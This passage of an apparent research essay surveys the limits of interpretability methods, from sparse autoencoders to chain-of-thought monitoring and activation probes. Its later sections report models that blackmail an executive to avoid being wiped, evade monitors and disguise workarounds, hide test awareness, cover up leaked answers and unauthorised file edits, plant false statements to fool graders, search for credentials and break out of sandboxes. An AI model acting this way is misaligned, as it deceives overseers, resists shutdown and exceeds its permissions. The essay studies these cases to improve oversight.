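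There is direct evidence that this problem gets worse with scale. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's design. When they held the number of active features fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The fixed number of active features may explain part of this. If a larger model uses more concepts at once, an autoencoder limited to 32 active features will miss more of them, as we would expect from the compressed-sensing condition.

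### Dictionaries with the wrong entries

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, one feature often splits into several. This can be useful. For example, Barez and colleagues describe a "bank" feature that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the number of features then depends partly on the dictionary's size, so researchers can't count a model's concepts by counting dictionary entries.

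Feature absorption is more dangerous because it makes a detector fail without any sign of trouble. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already represents that the word starts with S. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for two. In the same way, a feature for deception might respond to most lies but not to false reports of test results, if the dictionary had a separate feature for those. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds and the feature doesn't, but this only works for concepts they have already thought of.

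Splitting and absorption come from the autoencoder's objective and the size of its dictionary, and no result cited here shows that model size itself makes them worse. It may do so indirectly, because larger models need larger dictionaries. Gao and colleagues also warn that as features become more specific, it gets easier to describe them too broadly. Their example is a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" still scores well on a common automated test, because the test gives too much credit for covering the cases where the feature is active and too little for excluding the rest.

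The results also vary between training runs. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to recur, while rare ones vary substantially. Combining several runs helps but multiplies the compute required. The problem is unsolved for models of every size, and its relation to scale is unclear. The overall match rate understates the problem for safety, because a feature for some unusual kind of sabotage would probably be rare.

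Other features span more than one direction, such as the circles that models use to represent days of the week. An autoencoder can place a separate feature at each point of the circle, but a list of seven days leaves out the arrangement that lets the model do arithmetic with them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point to recent work that uses sparse coding to find higher-dimensional features too, so better methods may solve this problem. It is unknown whether stronger models rely on such shapes more often.

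In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated test rated the features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. Text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. Interpretable features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. The result held across the model sizes they tested, so the flaw is in how researchers judge autoencoders, and the result doesn't suggest that larger models are harder to untangle. Researchers can guard against this flaw by checking how changing a feature affects the model's behaviour.

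### Following features across layers

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's state at one layer, but describing a circuit requires explaining how each state produces the next. In 2025, Anthropic addressed this with the cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that transform each token's features separately. Each transcoder feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. A feature that persists through ten layers can then appear once in the explanation instead of ten times.

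Researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to other features and to the model's answer on a given prompt. The Dallas circuit came from such a graph. To make the replacement match the model exactly on that prompt, they add the remaining error back in at each layer and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore shows how the model used the information it attended to, but not why it attended to that information.

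Without these corrections the match is much worse. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer model, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on only about half of the prompts. Matching the token is also easier than understanding the model. Lindsey and colleagues, in the study that traced the Dallas circuit, said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

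The cost rises faster than the size of the model, because a feature at each layer needs a separate set of connections to every later layer. Barez and colleagues put the number of parameters at

(*ed*²/2)(*L*² + 3*L*)

for a model with *L* layers of width *d*, where *e* is the number of features per dimension. An ordinary transformer has roughly 12*Ld*² parameters, so the transcoder is about *e*(*L* + 3)/24 times as large as the model it explains. With *e* = 32, that is 57 times for a model with 40 layers and 111 times for one with 80. These are rough figures for a full transcoder with the usual design, but they show that the relative cost nearly doubles with depth even if the number of features per dimension stays the same.

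Training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small Google model, took about 3,844 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. A large developer can easily afford this and can use the same transcoder for many investigations. But according to Barez and colleagues, applications were still scarce in 2026, probably because transcoders are hard to train at scale and to use on realistic tasks. Systematic studies of how their accuracy changes with model size were also limited.

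### Taking apart the weights

Activations are the results of a computation, and the weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how it is done. Some researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues split a network's weights into components that add up to the original:

*W* ≈ *P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₃ + …

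They look for components that are as simple as possible, and for a split in which any one input needs only a few of them. A component isn't needed for an input if removing it doesn't change the output.

Decomposing the weights into components avoids some of the problems with dictionaries. The components must reproduce the weights themselves, so there is little room for the unexplained remainder that autoencoders leave. A component can also span several layers. Circular features pose no special problem, because the method searches for the mechanism that uses the circle and doesn't require the circle to be a direction.

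Braun and colleagues recovered the mechanisms they expected, but only in toy networks, and their method required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey improved on both counts, which allowed them to decompose slightly larger and more complex networks. These experiments show that the idea can work when researchers already know a network's mechanisms, but not whether a model with hundreds of billions of weights would divide into components that are each simple and rarely needed. If such a model relies on many components at once, the decomposition would be no easier to understand than a dictionary with thousands of active features.

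### Training models to be sparse

A developer could also avoid superposition by training a different kind of model. In 2022 Anthropic tried this with softmax linear units, which let strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons acquired a single clear meaning. But the suppressed neurons still carried many mixed features at very low strength, and a later step that rescales the activations amplified them again. Barez and colleagues describe this as smuggling. Training still favored packing in more features, so the model carried them in these weak activations instead. By 2024 Bereska and Gavves thought that building models without mixed neurons might be impractical until researchers had orders of magnitude more computing power.

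OpenAI's 2025 weight-sparse transformers constrain the whole network instead of one layer. The researchers started with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing how many they kept. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights remain. Each neuron then receives input from only a few others, so researchers can trace a small circuit for a particular task. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity of components with its average value. The model failed the task when they replaced the circuit's activity, but could still do the task when they replaced the activity of everything else.

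Sparsity reduces a model's performance at a given size. Barez and colleagues report that making a sparse model larger can partly offset this loss, because the larger model can match a smaller one's performance with simpler circuits or perform better with circuits of the same complexity. This is the most hopeful scaling result for tractability, since it is the only one here in which a larger model is easier to read at a fixed level of ability. But it has held only for very small models. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult, and training takes substantially more compute than for an ordinary model.

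With this approach, researchers would no longer need to untangle whatever model a developer builds, but developers would have to choose a more expensive and initially weaker design. A company racing its competitors would have little reason to do so voluntarily. Less drastic versions may be easier to adopt. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2026 that fine-tunes an ordinary language model together with its sparse autoencoder and forces the feature directions closer to right angles. This brings the model closer to meeting the conditions under which a dictionary is unique, but the fine-tuning also has to preserve the model's abilities.

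### Choosing how much detail to keep

The methods above try to recover as many features as they can. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, February 2026) instead proposes deciding which details can safely be left out. "Scale" here means level of detail, not the size of a model. The paper borrows renormalisation from physics, where it explains why engineers can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule.

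In each step of renormalisation, a physicist averages over the finest details, then adjusts the remaining description so that it still predicts large-scale measurements correctly. Repeating this step shows which quantities fade away as the description gets coarser and which ones, called "relevant", matter more. Greenspan and colleagues want to do the same with a network's features, and to bound how much the discarded features could affect the network's behaviour.

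On this view, feature splitting may not be a fault. A dictionary with one feature for scientists and a larger dictionary with separate features for Einstein and Turing could both be right, at different resolutions. There would be no single correct number of features, so researchers would choose a resolution that suits their question, ideally no finer than the smallest distinctions the model has learned.

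If this worked, it would help especially as models grow, because the number of features a safety check needed might rise much more slowly than the number in the model. But it requires a clean separation between coarse and fine structure. Physicists can order the details of a gas by distance or energy, but a language model has no obvious equivalent. Greenspan and colleagues list candidates, such as the length of text over which a feature stays active, and expect that the right one will have to be discovered. They propose a research programme rather than a tested method, and they don't claim that networks strictly obey the physicists' theory.

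A method that ranked details by their average effect would also have the weakness of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure, which is barely affected by rare but catastrophic behaviour. The bound would have to hold for the worst input as well as the typical one, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues' results suggest that this can be much harder. Even with a known dictionary, the guaranteed limit on active features was far below the limit for a random selection of features.

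## Does understanding a single forward pass explain a model that reasons at length?

Even a perfect dictionary of features that people could understand would describe only what happens within one forward pass. The single-pass premise is that this is enough to explain the model. Researchers rarely stated the premise because for years they studied image classifiers and short answers like the one in the Dallas circuit, where relying on it caused no problems. That changed when developers began to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

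In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team pointed out that most single-pass methods don't generalise to reasoning models. It called the area extremely neglected, since most of the interesting behaviour in leading models involves reasoning. The team considers the problem tractable, but admitted it couldn't yet reverse engineer one fairly ordinary solution to a maths problem.

### What a circuit for one token leaves out

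Suppose a shop owner asks an AI agent whether a price rise reduced sales. The model reasons about the sales figures and first concludes that it did. Then it writes "Wait", notes that the figures may include a week when the shop was closed, and runs a program to check. The program returns a corrected table. The model works through the table and answers "no" 2,000 tokens after writing "Wait".

A circuit for "no" would probably show the model copying a conclusion from a few lines earlier, which doesn't explain how the model reached that conclusion. A circuit for "Wait" would be more informative. It might show that a feature for missing data raised the word's probability from 2% to 30%. But the model picks each token at random according to such probabilities, so the circuit couldn't explain why "Wait" came up this time. It also couldn't show what would have happened if another token had been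 picked. Perhaps the model would have noticed the closure a few sentences later anyway. The corrected table came from a program outside the network, so no circuit explains its contents.

If *x* is the question, *a* the answer and *c* everything in between, including what the tools return, then

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ P(*c* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *c*)

where the sum covers every course the reasoning might take. A circuit for the final token explains P(*a* | *x*, *c*) for the one course that the model took. Once the reasoning has stated a conclusion, the model will almost certainly repeat it, so nearly everything worth explaining is in P(*c* | *x*). In principle, the separate passes and the tools determine that term too. But nobody can add up all the possible courses, and 2,000 separate circuits wouldn't show which ones mattered.

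Sampling also interferes with the standard tools, many of which measure how much the output changes when an activation changes slightly. A slight change usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally switches it to another, so there is no gradual effect to trace. Attribution graphs also assume that a later layer never affects an earlier one. This is true within one pass, but the later layer affects which token the model writes, and the next pass starts from that token. Google DeepMind estimates that a model with about 50 layers can do about 100 sequential steps in one pass, and about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the shop example has about 200,000 steps between "Wait" and the answer.

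Experiments on the text are difficult too. If a researcher replaces "Wait" with "So" and keeps everything after it, the model reads off-policy text, meaning text it would hardly ever have written itself, and its response may not reflect its normal behaviour. If the researcher has the model write a new continuation instead, it may be completely different from the original, which makes the two versions hard to compare.

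### Resampling from a chosen sentence

One way around this is to compare many continuations instead of two. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had a model continue its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They defined the sentence's importance as

D_KL[*p*(answer | sentence replaced) ‖ *p*(answer | sentence kept)]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they differ. Models often write much the same sentence again, so the researchers counted only replacements with a different meaning.

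One study tested a small reasoning model on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those that did calculations.

In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits, and its chance of ending with the right answer fell from sentence to sentence. In sentence 13 it set out to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It later calculated 19 and attributed the difference from 20 to a leading zero it had counted. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, didn't reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the model hadn't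 yet done the calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues also looked inside the model and found that some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. These were often plans and reconsiderations too, but the match with the resampling results was loose, with an average correlation of 0.22.

Resampling could make single-pass tools useful again by showing which of several thousand passes to study. If "no" became much more likely once the model wrote "Wait", researchers could look for the circuit that produced "Wait". Google DeepMind, which supervised this work, thinks this might be enough but regards how to choose the passes as an open problem.

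The method may require too much computation to use on long reasoning. Testing every sentence of an average solution takes about 14,400 continuations. A text ten times as long has ten times as many sentences to test, and each continuation is also about ten times as long, so it requires about a hundred times as much computation. Agents are also difficult to test because researchers can't send a real email a hundred times to see what the model does next. They would have to simulate the tools, and a capable model might notice.

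The method also had a gap, because a model that loses an idea in one sentence may bring it back ten sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea stayed away, and counted the attempts. They applied this method to a scenario in which a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Models sometimes blackmail him, and in the reasoning that leads to this they write sentences about the importance of their own survival.

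In four publicly available models, the survival sentences took about one to four attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed what the model did. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and affected the model's behavior more. Someone who only read the reasoning could easily have picked the wrong cause. Macar and colleagues caution that the model's internal processing may not match its written reasoning, so the result doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive.

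They also confirmed that off-policy edits are misleading. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. When the model itself produced sentences with the same meaning at the same point, the rate fell much further, in some cases to zero.

Another of their experiments matters even for the weak form of the premise, which requires only a trace in one inspected pass. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 cases in which the hint shifted the model's answers but the written reasoning never mentioned it. Then they copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had influenced the answer through many small choices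 in the reasoning, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had the hint.

A probe for "someone has told me the answer" might have worked on the original run, when the hint was still in the prompt. After the transfer, it should find nothing because the model no longer has the hint, even though the answer is still biased. The same could happen with an agent that works from its own earlier notes, and inspecting only its later passes would then miss the cause.

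### What reasoning training changes

Researchers can ask how reasoning training changed the model instead of explaining a whole chain of thought. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) compares three models on maths problems: a base model without reasoning training, the reasoning model made from it, and a hybrid, which is the base model steered towards reasoning behaviours such as backtracking. If the hybrid does as well as the reasoning model, the steering has captured most of what the training added.

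This worked well for models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but less well for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to have taught these models when to use skills they already had. According to Google DeepMind, a base model can backtrack if someone forces it to write "wait", but it lacks good rules for when to backtrack.

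The result is encouraging for single-pass methods because a few behaviours account for much of the difference, and researchers can trigger each one with a steering vector. But it describes a model's general tendencies and doesn't explain any particular answer. It may also stop holding if developers use enough reinforcement learning to teach skills that the base model never had.

### Reading what the model writes

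Researchers who can't trace a long computation can still read the model's account of it. When a problem is too long for one forward pass, the model has to write down intermediate results, which a person or another model can monitor. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

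Monitorability is the extent to which such a reader can tell what a model is doing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability fell substantially with Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, released that September. In the tests, a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about Astra's behaviour, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning.

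Most of the fall came from Astra writing less, or sometimes nothing at all. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at length, though it remained in two test settings. Astra's wording could also be less clear. On coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary code organisation. Astra was also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. Astra also sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to.

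Astra may write less because it needs less written reasoning to solve a problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem each model can solve without any written reasoning, using the time a person would take as the measure of difficulty. It put Astra at 30.9 minutes and Sol at 3.6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough independent estimate of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, and warns that the existing problems are too short to measure it well.

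This is bad for monitoring but partly good for the single-pass premise. A solution that fits into one pass involves no sampling, so circuit methods at least apply to it. But the pass must do more computation, which probably makes it harder to interpret.

Harder problems still require written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to solve maths problems that took it at least 1,000 tokens while it worked on an unrelated programming task, and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that could read everything always caught it, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed inside innocent text. But the problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning have become much harder in one generation. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models that go beyond the chain of thought. One option it is investigating is monitoring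 activations, so developers who rely on the chain of thought where interpretability falls short may end up needing interpretability anyway.

### Reasoning in vectors

Monitors would have even less to read if models stopped reasoning in words. In an ordinary transformer, each layer can look up what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the first layer receives the result of a whole pass only as a token. In latent reasoning models, it receives a vector instead. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 10,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 160,000 bits. Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably switch to vectors eventually for this reason, and that this would break chain-of-thought monitoring.

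If a model passes vectors from one step to the next without any random choice, some of the trouble with sampling might disappear, because the effect of a slight change can be traced smoothly across steps. But resampling would have no sentences to work on, and someone would have to translate the vectors into language. NLAs might do this, but the details they invent would be a more serious problem without written reasoning to check them against.

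The latest evidence about frontier models concerns Astra, which uses a looped transformer in part of its design. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Astra probably passes no additional vectors from one token to the next, and it still writes a chain of thought. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, thinks the alarm is exaggerated, because running 22 layers twice is in effect a 44-layer model that stores only half the weights. If so, researchers could treat each loop as extra layers and apply their usual methods, though analyzing a deeper model takes more work.

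Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI is also "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its written reasoning. But even a factor of two may matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an uncertain estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the problems a model can solve without written reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the depth would let a model solve problems about six times as long, although repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

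*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports an informal test in which models tracked the value of a variable through a series of sums without writing anything. Astra managed sequences about four times as long as Sol did. The post calls the result surprising given Pachocki's statement, but not proof that the statement is wrong.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low and could easily raise it. Published experiments are mixed on whether more loops would help. One model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops, but a newer, larger one used only two. Kahn reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

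Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking this by measuring how many sequential steps a model can take without putting anything into readable language. Developers can calculate that number from the architecture and planned settings before training starts, whereas they can test monitorability only on a model that exists. Outsiders would need the same details to calculate it. In early September 2026, Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture in the future.

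## Can a model's internals be trusted not to mislead those who read them?

OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring partly because its models now write down less of their reasoning. Monitoring activations would help only if they are harder to falsify than text. They may be, because a model can leave a deceptive plan out of its answer but has to represent the plan somewhere to carry it out. But a reading tool detects only a signature of the plan, such as activity along one direction, and that signature can change while the plan stays the same.

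A model's internals can mislead the people who read them in three ways. Training may reward the model for looking harmless to an interpretability tool. Later training may change the model's representations for unrelated reasons, so that a tool built before the change gives wrong readings. The model may also alter its own activations on purpose.

### How much ability each failure takes

Suppose a developer trains a model to maximise

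*R* − λ*s*(*h*)

where *R* is the reward for doing the task, *s*(*h*) is the score that a deception probe gives the activations, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Say that honest work earns 6 and deception earns 10, but the probe's penalty takes 5 off whenever it detects deception. Honesty then wins by 6 to 5. But deception that the probe doesn't detect still earns 10, so the formula favours it over both. Whether training ever gets there depends on how hard that version is to find.

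When a probe's output counts toward the training reward, a model can learn to evade the probe without knowing that it exists or wanting to hide anything, because training adjusts the weights in whatever direction raises the total reward. Any model that can learn the task could in principle learn to evade the probe too.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and his co-authors, warned early on that optimising a model to look right in the paper's interface "may lead to the model fooling us", a warning that *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* quotes. The interface was for image classifiers, which don't plan or scheme, so the warning can't have depended on a model being able to do either.

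Drift doesn't require any ability either. Suppose a probe measures activity along a direction *p*, and a later version of the model represents the same concept along a direction at an angle θ to *p*. If the concept is present at strength α, the probe now reads

α cos θ

plus any interference from other features. At 60 degrees the reading falls by half, and at 90 degrees the concept disappears from it. The probe may also start to respond to some other concept that has moved closer to *p*.

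Anthropic saw a form of drift in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A feature might therefore still be active afterwards but no longer do what its label suggests.

Drift is easier to deal with than training pressure, because nothing in training favors signatures that the tool misses. Developers can retrain their probes and dictionaries on each new version if people can still label the examples. Hubinger's 2019 post also describes "model diffing", a plan to compare models systematically and find which concepts have changed. But if a developer reuses an old tool to save time, it may fail without the developer noticing.

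A model that deliberately hides a plan from an interpretability tool needs a reason to hide it, some idea of what the tool looks for, and enough control over its activations to change that signal without disrupting the plan. Of these, ordinary capability tests are least likely to measure control over activations.

### Tests that models recognise

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked safer than it was because it recognised when it was being tested. Its measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a direction representing test awareness from its activations. The true rate outside tests may not be 8%, because subtracting any direction can disrupt a model's behaviour.

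Anthropic measured test awareness in Mythos Preview more directly, using an activation verbalizer, which translates activations into English as a natural language autoencoder does. Researchers first removed test scenarios that openly mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer just before each reply, where the model often stores information about what it is about to write, and checked whether its output described a test.

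Anthropic found unspoken test awareness in about 29% of the conversations. It was much less common in individual replies:

- 83.0% showed no sign of test awareness, spoken or unspoken;
- 9.4% were ambiguous;
- 7.6% showed it clearly, and in most of these the model didn't mention it in writing.

In one conversation, a user of a fictional illegal marketplace asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and, in its written reasoning, discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

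For comparison, Anthropic checked 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for coding. The verbalizer found unspoken test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies, or roughly 0.3%. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer describes everything as a test. But ordinary coding rarely resembles a dramatic safety scenario, and Anthropic acknowledges that false positives may be more common when the stakes are higher. The 29% figure is also rough because a linear probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

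Anthropic then subtracted directions related to test awareness from an early version of the model, including directions that represented being in a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when watched. To check that steering alone wasn't responsible for any change, the researchers also subtracted directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it.

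Suppressing test awareness made Mythos Preview misbehave moderately more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with test awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally did. So, unlike Sonnet 4.5, it doesn't seem to have owed most of its good results to recognising tests.

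The increase in misuse has two possible explanations. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's discussion of a similar result for that model. The model may cooperate with misuse more often outside tests, or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises a malicious request. A stranger's request for uranium is implausible whether or not the conversation is a test, and a model that can no longer notice this may be easier to fool both in tests and in real use.

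Steering Opus 4.6 also made the model write less about being tested, but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of it. If the same was true of Mythos Preview, suppression may have removed only part of that awareness, and its full effect on behaviour could be larger than Anthropic measured.

### Concealment in Mythos Preview

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic's monitoring found clear examples in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none from the final version.

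To look for such behaviour inside the model, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. An automated system wrote pairs of texts that differed in whether they involved a listed concept, such as deception or unsafe behaviour, and used them to identify matching features. Researchers added features they noticed while studying individual transcripts. They then flagged training transcripts in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Many of these were harmless, because a deception feature can also be active when the model reads about deception or writes a story about a liar. The researchers filtered these out and reviewed the most worrying of the rest by hand.

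In one cover-up, the model had to estimate a number without looking at database records that contained the answer. While fixing another problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was accidental. The model then submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from and widened its margin of error so that the answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did so.

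In another case, the model found a way to edit files that it had no permission to change, and set up the workaround to delete itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that the deletion kept later file comparisons clean. The excuse was plausible, but features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer described the deletion as a cleanup to avoid detection.

The database case is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", and anyone reading that could have caught it. In a clearer example, from training, the model was supposed to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate a document). It used them anyway and added a variable to the code that served no function and stated that no macros had been used. Nothing the model wrote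 mentioned a grader, but the verbalizer's text described the variable as a trick to mislead automated checks.

The tools don't always give matching results. In another training example, the model deleted a test file after an instruction not to modify any. On about 10% of the tokens, the verbalizer detected signs that the model was reasoning about a grader, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for graders. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to include the feature. A developer who relied on the autoencoder alone would have seen signs of rule-breaking but missed the reasoning about how to get away with it. A model can therefore look innocent because the tool is incomplete, even if the model isn't obfuscating anything.

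The suppression experiments targeted test awareness, so they can't show whether the concealment features caused the cover-ups. Anthropic also didn't test whether the unspoken reasoning about graders affected what the model did. The closest experiment used a session in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. When researchers subtracted a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching and tried to do the task by ordinary means. When they added the feature strongly, the model also searched less, but because it called the task unsafe and refused.

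This makes a high reading hard to interpret. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so it could be active in a model that is about to misbehave or in one that is about to stop. A monitor that treats every high reading as bad intent could flag a model for being cautious.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reported much the same pattern. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its internals indicated that it recognised them as transgressive at the time. It was often aware of being tested or graded but didn't always say so.

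Grader awareness increased during the training of Mythos 5 and was lower in deployment. Anthropic also found that steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding environments. Ordinary training apparently taught the model to represent its grader, so if a developer made activations part of the grade, training might teach a model to represent that part of the grading too.

Anthropic released its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model with stricter safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both versions more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real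 use harder to predict. The finding is mildly reassuring about obfuscation, though, because the models stated these suspicions openly.

Anthropic now has an AI investigator examine each test transcript with interpretability tools, and a judge score the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internals connect the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. This is stricter than the measure behind the 29% figure for Mythos Preview, which counted any clear sign of unspoken awareness, so the numbers aren't comparable. The table shows the new scores, which the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, alongside the results of a separate test that Help Net Security describes. In that test, Anthropic put models in a weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and gave them tasks that they could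 mostly solve only by breaking out.

| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice | Scenarios in which the model used credentials or files outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Growing test awareness probably doesn't explain most of Mythos 5.2's improvement over its predecessor. Like Sonnet 4.5, Mythos 5.2 both behaved better and showed more test awareness than the model before it. But Opus 5.5 broke out of the sandbox almost as rarely, with about the same test awareness as Mythos 5.1. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two columns come from different tests and a model may be far more suspicious of a weak sandbox than of an ordinary conversation.

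Subtracting the direction for test awareness during the sandbox test would be a better check. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, outsiders know that the model often recognises tests but not how far to discount its results.

### Hidden from readers of text, visible to readers of activations

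A model's activations can reveal a deception that its words conceal. In the clearest of these cases, the internals showed something the written record left out. Sonnet 4.5 did not reveal how much its good behaviour depended on recognising tests, and Mythos Preview did not mention a grader when it added a false declaration to its code. At least for these models, controlling what they write is evidently easier than controlling their activations.

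For now, this evidence supports the weak form of the non-obfuscation premise. Current tools can still often detect signatures of test awareness and concealment, even in models that outperform most people at coding. The evidence doesn't support the strong form, which would have to hold for every computation that matters.

One objection is that a search of this kind finds only what wasn't hidden from it. Anthropic's results would look the same if Mythos Preview had also concealed some thoughts from the sparse autoencoder and the verbalizer, so the results can't rule out such concealment.

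The objection is decisive against cases that the tools themselves found, such as the training transcripts that Anthropic flagged because a feature was unusually active. It is weaker when researchers learn about an incident from the model's actions and only then look at its internals, because the internals might have shown nothing. The cover-ups seem to have been found this way, since the monitoring that found clear examples used transcripts. Anthropic says its tools "regularly" revealed representations of rule-breaking or concealment in the misbehaviour it analysed, but doesn't say how often they failed to.

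Hindsight can still mislead analysts, because someone who already knows that a model covered its tracks can search a large dictionary of features for active ones that fit the story. In the session where Mythos Preview searched for credentials, the tools showed that the model represented its actions as risky but gave no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. A fairer test would mix activations from known incidents with activations from ordinary sessions and ask analysts to separate them without seeing what the model had done.

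Could a second tool reveal how much the first one missed? Biologists count animals in a similar way, by catching some twice. If one tool flags *a* transcripts, another flags *b*, and *m* transcripts appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*ab*/*m*

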